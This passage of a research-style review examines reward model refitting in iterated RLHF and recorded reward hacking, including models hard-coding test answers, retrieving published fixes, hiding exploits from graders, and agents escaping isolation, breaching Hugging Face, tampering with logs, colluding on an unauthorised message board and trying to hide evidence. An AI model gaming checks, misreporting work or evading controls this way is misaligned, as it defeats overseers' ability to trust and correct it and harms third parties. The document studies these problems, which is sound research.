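Reward models for language models probably don't meet the condition. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, observe that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that scores best against it, so there is generally no useful limit on ε. They multiplied the penalty for leaving the starting behaviour by 0.0001. A policy that exactly maximized the penalized reward would then multiply the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000 if its reward were only 0.001 higher. Real training stops well short of that maximum, which is one reason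 refitting can still behave reasonably.

### Stable but bad

Refitting can converge to the worst possible model, as an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows. The model's parameter θ can lie between −2 and 2, β and γ are 1, and ε is 0.75, which is within the limit for convergence. Once the data have responded to the model, its loss is −0.25θ², so the best values of θ are −2 and 2 and the worst is 0. Each refit minimizes the loss on the current data, but it also multiplies θ by 0.75, which moves it closer to 0. If θ starts at 2, the loss after the data respond rises from −1 to −0.56, then to −0.32, and approaches 0.

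Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas confirmed but don't learn whether those ideas hold up outside it. Perdomo and colleagues do prove that stable models lie close to the best ones when the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data change sharply. But the bound on this distance grows with ε, and Miller and colleagues show that it can be too large to be informative.

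A stable reward model predicts people's judgements of the policy's current outputs as accurately as it can, but those outputs may still be poor. In the four-plan example of learned reward corrections, the corrections stopped because the labeller had no more objections, even though the policy had never tried the best plan.

### A policy that ignores its effect on the reward model

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) explains how such a bad resting point can arise. In its Stackelberg game, the policy is the leader, and the reward model follows by refitting to judgements of the policy's answers.

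Let θ now stand for the policy's parameters and φ\*(θ) for the reward model that results from refitting on the policy's outputs. The policy's payoff is J(θ, φ\*(θ)), its average reward minus the penalty for leaving its starting behaviour. Changing θ affects J both directly and through the refit, so the gradient (the direction in which the payoff rises fastest) has two terms:

total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ\*/dθ)

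The ordinary term, ∂J/∂θ, is calculated with the reward model held fixed. The steering term accounts for how the policy's outputs change the reward model and how that change affects the policy's reward. Standard algorithms use only the ordinary term.

A simplified, one-dimensional version of their model shows why this matters. Suppose an answer's worth depends only on its length. Three paragraphs are worth 10, two or four are worth 7.4, and one or five are worth 3. The reward model can only multiply the number of paragraphs by a slope, so it cannot represent a best length. The penalty for leaving the starting behaviour is 0.1 times the length squared, so the policy's best response to a slope *s* is to write 5*s* paragraphs. Each refit changes the slope slightly, raising it when people value the answers more than the reward model predicted.

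| Slope | Length in paragraphs | Predicted reward | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.93 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The answers improve until they reach three paragraphs and then get worse. The process stops when the reward model's prediction equals the true worth of the answers the policy writes. A developer who then compared the model's scores for those answers with human judgements would find no error. The model would still predict only 2.8 for a three-paragraph answer, which is too low, but nobody corrects this because the policy no longer writes answers of that length.

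At the resting point, the ordinary term is zero, because a slightly shorter answer lowers the reward as much as it lowers the penalty, but the steering term is not zero. If the policy cut its answers to 4.5 paragraphs, people would value them at 5.1, the refit would raise the slope to 1.13, and the reward would rise from 4.4 to 5.1. A policy optimized with this effect included would settle at about 2.9 paragraphs, worth nearly 10.

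Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for cases where a policy that drops the steering term fails to reach the better outcome. For a linear reward model in many dimensions, they prove that an idealized policy settles at a point worse than the best available if the refits are small. The refits also can never correct the direction of the reward model's preferences, because the policy only produces outputs in the direction the model favoured at the start, and judgements of those outputs can only strengthen or weaken that preference.

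They also describe, but do not prove, a less stable kind of collapse. The policy moves to outputs that the reward model overrates, and by the time a refit corrects those scores, the policy has moved to another region where the model is wrong. This is displacement, whereas their theorem describes a process that settles in a bad state.

Foresight helps because, if developers fit a reward model by least squares with a free constant term, its average prediction on its training data equals the average judgement. A policy that maximizes its average reward after the refit therefore maximizes people's average judgement of its answers. The benefit depends on how accurate those judgements are. If a policy can win approval with wrong answers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, foresight does not remove the incentive to give them.

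### Restoring the missing term

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering term to the reward. Calculating the exact term for a large model takes too much computation, so they use an approximation that lowers an answer's reward in proportion to how far the reward model overrates it and how strongly the answer would affect the reward model's score for it. The approximation raises the reward of underrated answers in the same way.

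Suppose the reward model scores a flattering answer 8 and an honest one 6, while people value them at 3 and 7. If the correction is 0.8 times the error, the flattering answer's reward falls to 4 and the honest one's rises to 6.8. The policy then learns to give the honest answer before any refit.

This relaxed version of FPO requires the true worth of every answer, which developers don't know. A lookahead version instead estimates the reward model's error from the change between two successive versions of the model. If a refit has just lowered an answer's score, the old score was probably too high. In the language-model experiment below, the estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

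The mathematics assumes that the sets of possible outputs and parameters are compact (closed and bounded), that the functions are smooth, and that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that each refit has a single best answer. Neural networks generally violate strong convexity. Gauthier and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss at 81 points in one of their simulations and found a direction of negative curvature at every point. Their approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one calculated from the formula, but the formula isn't guaranteed to hold at those points.

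### Experiments with and without foresight

In the simulation, a policy chose a point in ten-dimensional space, and the point's true worth peaked at one target. The reward model was a small neural network trained on only the 50 most recent outputs. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy moved towards the target and then drifted away, while the policy with FPO reached the target. This version of FPO used the points' true worth, so the comparison shows what foresight can do with perfect information.

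Gauthier and colleagues also tried two ordinary changes without FPO. Widening the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units each largely removed the collapse. So did keeping every past output, but enlarging the memory from one output to 500 did not reliably help. Collapse in this simulation depended on a reward model that was too simple for the true preferences or that kept too few past outputs. Developers can often fix both problems without changing how they train the policy.

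The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt, the reward model picked one, and the policy trained on it. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
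|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

General knowledge scores hardly differed between the three policies. The relaxed version had a clear advantage, but it consulted the simulated labeller whenever it chose an answer, while standard training used the labeller only to refit the reward model. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better information rather than foresight. The lookahead version did not have this extra access to the labeller, so its smaller advantage is a fairer measure of what developers could achieve. That result comes from one training run with each method, so further runs could easily overturn it.

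The experiment also doesn't directly show that standard training collapsed. Its simulated labeller, a frozen copy of the starting model, preferred answers it could easily predict, but the final test measured truthfulness. The test also compared the trained policies only with each other, not with the starting model.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues found that refitting mostly helped. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter language model, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. A separate 7-billion-parameter model stood in for the human labellers, and its score, the gold score, served as the true reward. In each round, they collected judgements on 1,000 prompts, refitted the reward model and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds for each version.

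The experiments tested for overoptimisation, in which a policy's proxy reward keeps rising while its gold score falls. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting behaviour. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance if the policy restarted from the original model each time. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores shrank from round to round, but only slightly after the third. Some overoptimisation remained in every version tested.

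Keeping all past judgements gave the best results. Using only the newest judgements, or averaging the reward models from several rounds, still did much better than a single round. Larger reward models did better throughout, and their advantage was greatest when several of them scored each answer together.

The policy's starting point mattered even more. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to its outputs becoming less varied. Starting each round partway between the last starting point and the trained policy worked better on average, but did not restore the runs that had overoptimised most. A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit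 a worse one. Similarly, Beigi and colleagues' coding model quickly resumed hacking when the flawed reward returned.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies differ in almost every respect that the theory treats as important.

| | Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama | Wolf and colleagues, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4,000 | 500 | 4 |
| Policy training per round | 15 steps | 1 chosen answer | 6,000 steps |
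| Policy starts each round from | Last policy | Last policy | Original model |
| Judgements used | 50 most recent | Newest only | All |
| Reward model | Small network | Only the final layer trains | 70 million parameters |

Wolf and colleagues' study and the simulation gave similar results under similar conditions. In both, a policy that continued from round to round did badly, while keeping all the data and enlarging the reward model helped. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which conditions are typical.

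The number of rounds makes the results harder to reconcile. In the length example, the answers improved until the slope reached 0.60 and then declined, so a study that stopped early would have reported steady progress. The four-round study therefore can't rule out a later decline. But its rounds were much larger, and the gap between the reward model and the gold scores shrank as its results improved. In the length example, that gap first widened and closed only as the answers got worse.

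Neither study tested labellers with blind spots. Gauthier and colleagues' simulation used the true worth, and the other experiments treated a model's preferences as correct by definition. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often stabilize their blind spots instead of fixing them. Refitting can't remove an exploit that fools the labellers, because their new judgements repeat the mistaken score. Training a larger reward model on more data would reproduce the labellers' mistake more faithfully.

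### Displacement, a bad resting point or improvement

The models predict displacement when the policy responds sharply to small changes in the reward and the reward model trains mostly on recent outputs. The penalty for leaving the starting behaviour limits how far the policy can move between refits. A weak penalty and a long training run make ε large, so the policy can reach a new overrated region in every round.

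A bad resting point is more likely when the policy changes gradually. The refits can settle, but where they settle depends on what the reward model can represent and which answers the policy still produces. Developers could easily mistake a bad resting point for having run out of exploits, because the reward model's scores match people's judgements and further refits change nothing. To tell the two apart, they would need people to judge answers that the policy no longer writes, such as samples from the original model or answers written by people.

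Refitting improves the policy when the reward model is large enough to represent people's preferences, the developers keep old judgements, and each round starts from a policy that hasn't learned the exploits. Wolf and colleagues' results fit this case. Even in their later rounds, though, the reward model's scores diverged from the gold scores again once the policy had moved far enough. Each refit let the policy move further before the scores diverged, but a longer training run could still take it past that point.

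## What laboratories and evaluators report from successive models

In the worked example, a more capable policy brought exploit D back after three successful patches, as did a harder task. AI laboratories do something similar on a large scale when they patch their training environments, train a stronger model and publish its test results. Their reports are the most direct evidence on whether stronger models and longer tasks bring back patched exploits, although the reports were not designed to test this and the tests changed over time.

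### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new Claude model, describing how it tested the model. The card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, reports that the model sometimes wrote code to satisfy particular tests instead of solving the general problem. Most often the code just returned the values the tests expected. The model usually did this after several legitimate attempts had failed, which fits the argument that models turn to exploits when legitimate work no longer brings reward.

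Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers (models that read transcripts and flag problems) found it in the training records. Anthropic made partial fixes before release and said these had greatly reduced the behaviour in typical use, but gave no rates.

For the Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 system card, Anthropic collected difficult coding problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to cheat, checked that each had a reasonable honest solution, and used a classifier to detect cheating in each model's answers. It also measured cheating in two of its training environments. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic used a second version of the coding problems and reran the older models on it.

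| Model | Hack-prone problems, first version | Hack-prone problems, second version | First training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reported | 1% | 2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in about half of its attempts where cheating was most tempting, so the repairs made before its release had left many opportunities to cheat. While training the Claude 4 models, Anthropic repaired environments, made the reward harder to exploit and rewrote instructions that conflicted with what the reward measured. It also improved its classifiers and set up a team of reviewers trained to recognize hacks in coding environments.

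The training environment column is the easiest to compare, because each older model has the same figure in every card that includes it. The cheating rate there fell from 54% to 2% over several rounds of patching and several increasingly capable models. If each patch had only moved the policy to another exploit that earned as much reward, and the classifier could recognize that exploit, the rate would have stayed high.

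Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than Opus 4 on some of the tests and might be somewhat more likely to cheat in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did much better on every measure. Anthropic attributes most of the improvement to sturdier environments and rewards, and to monitoring that lets it respond quickly to new problems in training. This is the strongest claim by a laboratory that patching works, but the system card includes no experiment that separates the repairs from the other changes between the models, so the claim rests on Anthropic's own knowledge of its training.

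### A test built from old exploits

Testing on the hack-prone problems favours newer models. If two models each cheat on 10 problems out of 100, with no overlap, a test made only of the older model's ten problems would show a cheating rate of 100% for the older model and 0% for the newer one. Cheating that had only moved to other problems would appear to have been eliminated.

The first version of Anthropic's test set consisted of problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cheated. The second added problems on which Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had cheated, which raised their cheating rates from 4% to 14% and from 9% to 16%, respectively. Neither version included problems chosen because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cheated on them, so its 1% rate shows mainly that it rarely cheats where earlier models did.

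Anthropic advises readers to compare models with each other instead of relying on the absolute rates. Some of these comparisons changed between versions, although Anthropic says they did not. Sonnet 4 cheated a third as often as Opus 4.1 in the first version (4% against 12%) and equally often in the second. The training environment is less open to this objection, since Anthropic doesn't describe selecting it for an older model's failures, but its rate still depends on what the classifier detects.

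Anthropic also measured cheating on the same problems by running each solution on hidden tests, which a program that only returns the visible tests' answers should fail. In the first version, the classifier's rate fell from 44% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4% for Sonnet 4, while the hidden-test rate fell only from 23% to 12%, so Sonnet 4 could have been cheating in ways the classifier missed. In the second version, after Anthropic fixed some bugs in the hidden tests, the hidden-test rate was 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5% for Sonnet 4 and 1% for Sonnet 4.5. The two measures now agree much better, which makes it less likely that unnoticed hard-coding explains the improvement.

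### The cheating that remained

The Claude 4 models used similar kinds of reward hacks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but much less often. In one case, Claude Opus 4 had to make a program reject invalid version numbers, and one test wrongly required it to reject a valid one. The model added code that checked which test was running and raised the required error only for that test. In another case, it wrapped its output in an object that returned whatever values would pass the tests.

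Like plain hard-coding, these hacks work because the grader checks a few known cases, which the program can recognize. They are therefore new exploits in an old class, and hidden tests would expose most of them.

By Claude Sonnet 4.5, hard-coding had become rare and other hacks were more common. The model wrote tests that checked a stand-in for the program instead of the program, and it worked around bugs that it should have fixed. Hidden tests may not catch a weak test that the model wrote, so these hacks need a different fix. Anthropic also saw signs of a subtler problem, that the model tended to be overconfident and not critical enough of its own code. Anthropic monitors for this during training but had no evaluation that reliably measured how common it was in use. User reports gave it no reason to think the problem had grown.

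Sonnet 4.5's record is consistent with both convergence and displacement. The crude exploits that earlier models used had almost disappeared, and the remaining cheating had moved towards forms that Anthropic measured less well. Because hard-coding was once so common, the overall amount of cheating probably fell a great deal even if the subtler forms grew.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Anthropic also gave its models coding tasks that were impossible because of a faulty test or a missing component, without telling them. A model could report that the task was impossible or cheat to make it appear finished. In some runs, Anthropic instructed the model to write a general solution and to report a faulty test instead of coding around it.

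The table gives the share of attempts in which each model cheated, first without that instruction and then with it.

| Model | In Claude Code | Simpler set-up | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% / 80% | 85% / 85% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% / 7% | 70% / 28% | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% / 19% | 85% / 30% | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52% / 18% | 80% / 45% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 53% / 20% | |
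| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 45% / 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | | 37.5% / 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | | 45% / 12.5% |

The first column comes from tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. For the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic ran the same problems in a simpler set-up, and Opus 4's cheating rate without the instruction rose from 51% to 85%. Something in Claude Code had been reducing its cheating, and removing it changed the rate more than most changes of model did.

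The later figures are second-hand. Those for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, and those for Opus 4.7 come from All Things How. The test may have changed again, so only the last three rows are safe to compare with each other. All six rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts each. If so, 45% and 37.5% differ by only three attempts, which could easily be chance.

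Cheating has fallen much less on impossible tasks than on solvable ones. On the second version of the hack-prone problems, it fell from 64% to 1% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On impossible tasks without the instruction, it fell from 85% to 53%, and more capable models released in 2026 still cheated in 37.5% to 45% of attempts. This pattern matches the worked example, where even a poor exploit beats honest work that can't pass. A model trained on tasks that it can't solve honestly may also learn to cheat on new tasks.

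The instruction gives the model an honest way to finish, and it works better on some models than on others. In one example, a test expected a mathematical function to return about 0.15 when the correct answer was about 0.84. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hard-coded the answers to all four tests, including the three it could have passed honestly. When told not to, it still hard-coded the answer to the faulty test, but not the others. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4 scaled its correct result down to match the test and mentioned that the expected value looked wrong. With the instruction, it kept its correct program and reported the faulty test.

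Greater capability can therefore make a patch more effective, because a model that follows instructions better is easier to correct with a plain-language rule. The instruction cut Opus 4.7's cheating from 45% to 12.5% but Opus 4.6's only from 45% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with an instruction against hacking (31.6%) than without it (24.0%), while the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%.

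Anthropic originally reported cheating rates with the instruction of 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4, but later corrected them to 19% and 7%. The text beside the corrected table still gives the old reductions, more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4. With the corrected rates, the reductions are about 2.7-fold for Opus 4 and 7.3-fold for Sonnet 4, so the instruction worked better on Sonnet 4, not Opus 4 as first reported.

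### Answers that agents can look up

Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so each solution exists in the project's history or on the web. Exploit C in the worked example took advantage of this, and stronger agents readily use such exploits.

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Poolside reports that one of its reinforcement learning runs gained 20% on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro over a weekend and reached about 64%, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. No other benchmark showed a similar gain, so the developers suspected a hack. They easily found the main exploit and fixed it. The report lists at least two more hacks, and in the third the model searched the web for reference solutions. The numbered list doesn't establish that each hack replaced the one before, but an agent with several ways to find the same answer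 can lose one and still earn nearly as much reward.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, looked for the same behaviour in another company's model by using an agent to audit how Claude Opus 4.8 solved tasks on SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed off the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the model's scores fell sharply.

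Anthropic's cards report that hard-coding had nearly disappeared by Sonnet 4.5, but the 63% doesn't establish that one exploit displaced another, because the two companies measured different things and Anthropic may never have penalized retrieval. Retrieving a fix is normal work for a programmer whose employer wants the bug fixed, and whether it counts as cheating depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The case shows that a model can become better at using a class of exploits without a patch pushing it toward them.

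### Terminal-Bench repairs its leaderboard

The organizers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, have made their repairs in public. In March 2026, Monk Z examined the top-ranked agent, OB-1, and found that its software package hid part of its contents (*How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*). The developers had already deleted the key parts, but an archived copy survived.

Terminal-Bench's organizers then published new rules and an account of what had gone wrong. They removed OB-1 from the leaderboard because it had carried encrypted solutions inside its program, and its developers apologized. Another company's agent had uploaded the tests for each task during set-up. The company called this an accident, and the organizers invited it to resubmit. A third agent, ForgeCode, began each task by writing a file of notes, and several times it downloaded the solution from the web and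 put it in the notes. The organizers changed the scores for those attempts to zero.

Only the ForgeCode case resembles an exploit by a policy, because the agent found the answer during the task. In the other two, people had given the agent an advantage beforehand. Under the new rules, an agent that exploits a loophole scores zero on that attempt, while a submission that alters the benchmark or gives its agent information about particular tasks is removed entirely.

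The organizers could not remove the underlying flaw without changing the benchmark, because its tasks are public and agents have internet access. Instead, they require a full record of every successful attempt and have an agent judge read it for signs of cheating. Like the patches SocioHack's simulated regulators made, this forbids an outcome but leaves in place the access that makes it possible. The organizers also plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their own submissions. This is fair to honest developers, but it also lets a dishonest one adjust an agent until the judge passes it.

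In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. Nine relied on software that had since changed, and eight gave agents too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that did not match the tests, such as a task that asked for one database language and tested for another. None of the three categories of repair concerned exploits, even though audits by Zhong's and Zeng's groups found hackable tasks in the earlier version.

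These repairs could still discourage cheating, because an agent can't pass honestly if the tests contradict the instructions. After the repairs, at least one agent could solve every task, and most of the agents the organizers compared did better. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved the most, by 12.1%.

Small leads on the new version deserve caution. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that Sol scored 88.8 against 88.0 for GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that Sol sometimes cheats on tasks. With 89 tasks, solving a single task by cheating on every attempt would add about 1.1 points, more than Sol's 0.8-point lead.

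### METR and the longest tasks

METR is a research organization that tests AI models independently of the companies that build them. One of its main measures is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

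URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary of a METR report, says that at least 16% of successful attempts at tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. In some of these attempts, agents searched for hidden test cases or wrote self-modifying exploits.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

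| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As if they had not happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, but the spread is still informative, since counting the cheating as success makes the estimate at least 24 times as long. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, so it must have detected cheating in every attempt at them.

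The result does not settle whether stronger models generally cheat more. METR thinks Sol is not far beyond other leading models in software and research ability, so greater ability alone is unlikely to explain its record cheating rate. Differences in how companies train their models could matter more. METR adds that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, as Anthropic's change of set-up did for Opus 4.

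METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated openly. OpenAI does not penalize its models in training for what they write in their visible reasoning, because doing so would give them a reason to conceal their intentions. OpenAI also shared with METR a number of incidents that its monitoring had caught inside the company. In some, the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, and in at least one it tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence.

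### Agents that pursued the scorer

The Hugging Face break-in shows how far agents may go when a faulty evaluation rewards cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks, including ExploitGym, a set of challenges with an automated scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

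OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at the company for six days, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a cheat for all of ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, sometimes by tampering with logs.

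SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of this work concerned supposedly "impossible" challenges. The investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, as relayed by Small (2026), the models were instead searching for answers online.

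The right patch depends on whether the agents were looking for answers or trying to understand the scorer. If they were looking for answers, this was the same kind of exploit as downloading a published solution, carried out by models able to break into the place where they thought the answers might be. Keeping answers off any system the agents could reach would fix it. Understanding the scorer would be more widely useful to them. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, attacks on repaired verifiers succeeded far more often when the attacker could read the code. Agents that obtain the scorer's code can therefore undo much of the benefit of the repairs, and a designer may be wrong to assume that a sufficiently capable policy can't see the verifier.

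About 1,200 of the agents, working in separate environments, also found a way to pool what they learned by exchanging messages on a board that nobody had authorized. Suppose an agent working alone has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a certain exploit. The chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents finds it is about 70%, and with a message board all of them can then use it. A test of how often single agents find an exploit would not reveal this much larger search budget.

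The agents did not have to learn any of this during the evaluation the way a policy learns from reward, because the models were already able and inclined to cheat. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

There had also been warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May agents used a piece of shared software in unexpected ways to communicate, and in early July they compromised it so that it stopped working. The later escape used a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same software. This would be a clear case of displacement if OpenAI had closed the earlier route in between. Otherwise, the agents may just have had more than one way out.

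On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity that they traced to the agents' message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The case for patching assumes that designers notice each exploit and respond to it, but here the monitoring worked and staff underestimated the alert.

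CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has since taken measures to prevent agents from independently organizing complex cyberattacks. Such restrictions limit the harm an exploit can do but don't change what the scorer rewards, so agents facing an impossible challenge would still score higher by cheating.

### Old exploits, new variants and new abilities

The evidence differs by kind of exploit. Exploits that a laboratory knows about, can detect and meets often in training have become much rarer. The clearest example is Anthropic's figures for hard-coding, which improved while the models became more capable. This is hard to explain if every patch only moves the same amount of cheating elsewhere.

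Variants of old exploits kept appearing, and whether they matter depends on the repair. Copying answers from test files, reading the project's history and downloading a fix from the web all require the agent to have access to the answer. Cursor's experiment suggests that cutting off access blocks several of these exploits at once, whereas a judge that looks for each variant has to recognize every new one. The repairs to the SETA task about worker processes followed the same pattern.

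New abilities are harder to plan for. The flaws that let OpenAI's agents leave their environment existed before the agents did, but weaker agents probably could not have used them. In the terms of the exposure experiments, these flaws had close to zero exposure until models became capable enough. A developer could have fixed every exploit that earlier models used and still left these flaws open. Rerunning the hacker-fixer loop with each new model would reduce this risk.

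It isn't always clear which of these has happened. Sol's concealed exploits in intermediate submissions might be a more skilful form of the old search for hidden tests. But if intermediate submissions expose information that no one thought to protect, the exploits reveal a separate flaw that needs its own repair. Published descriptions are usually too short to settle the question, because they cover what the model did but not what the environment allowed.

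### What the published record leaves out

Laboratories usually report the hacking rate of a finished model. They seldom report how many patches they made, which ones failed, or what the model did next, which would help distinguish whether patching exhausts the exploits or only displaces them. Poolside's account of its weekend run is unusual because it follows particular hacks and their repairs. Anthropic's cards describe repairs only in general terms, such as "environment improvements", and compare models months apart, after the training data and methods have also changed.

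Each company also decides what to measure. Anthropic reported results from two training environments for Claude 4 and 4.1, but only one for Sonnet 4.5. The dropped environment had low rates throughout (2% to 4%), and Anthropic did publish Opus 4.1's regression, so there is no sign that it was hiding bad news. But nobody outside the company can check how well the remaining environment represents the others. Anthropic also notes that it designed its tests to provoke cheating, so they do not reflect how often models cheat in ordinary use.

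Independent evaluators have more freedom but depend on the companies for access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

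A low rate of cheating in a future model could be hard to interpret. METR says it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Distinguishing real improvement from concealment would require close access to a company's internal systems, which a test shortly before release does not provide.
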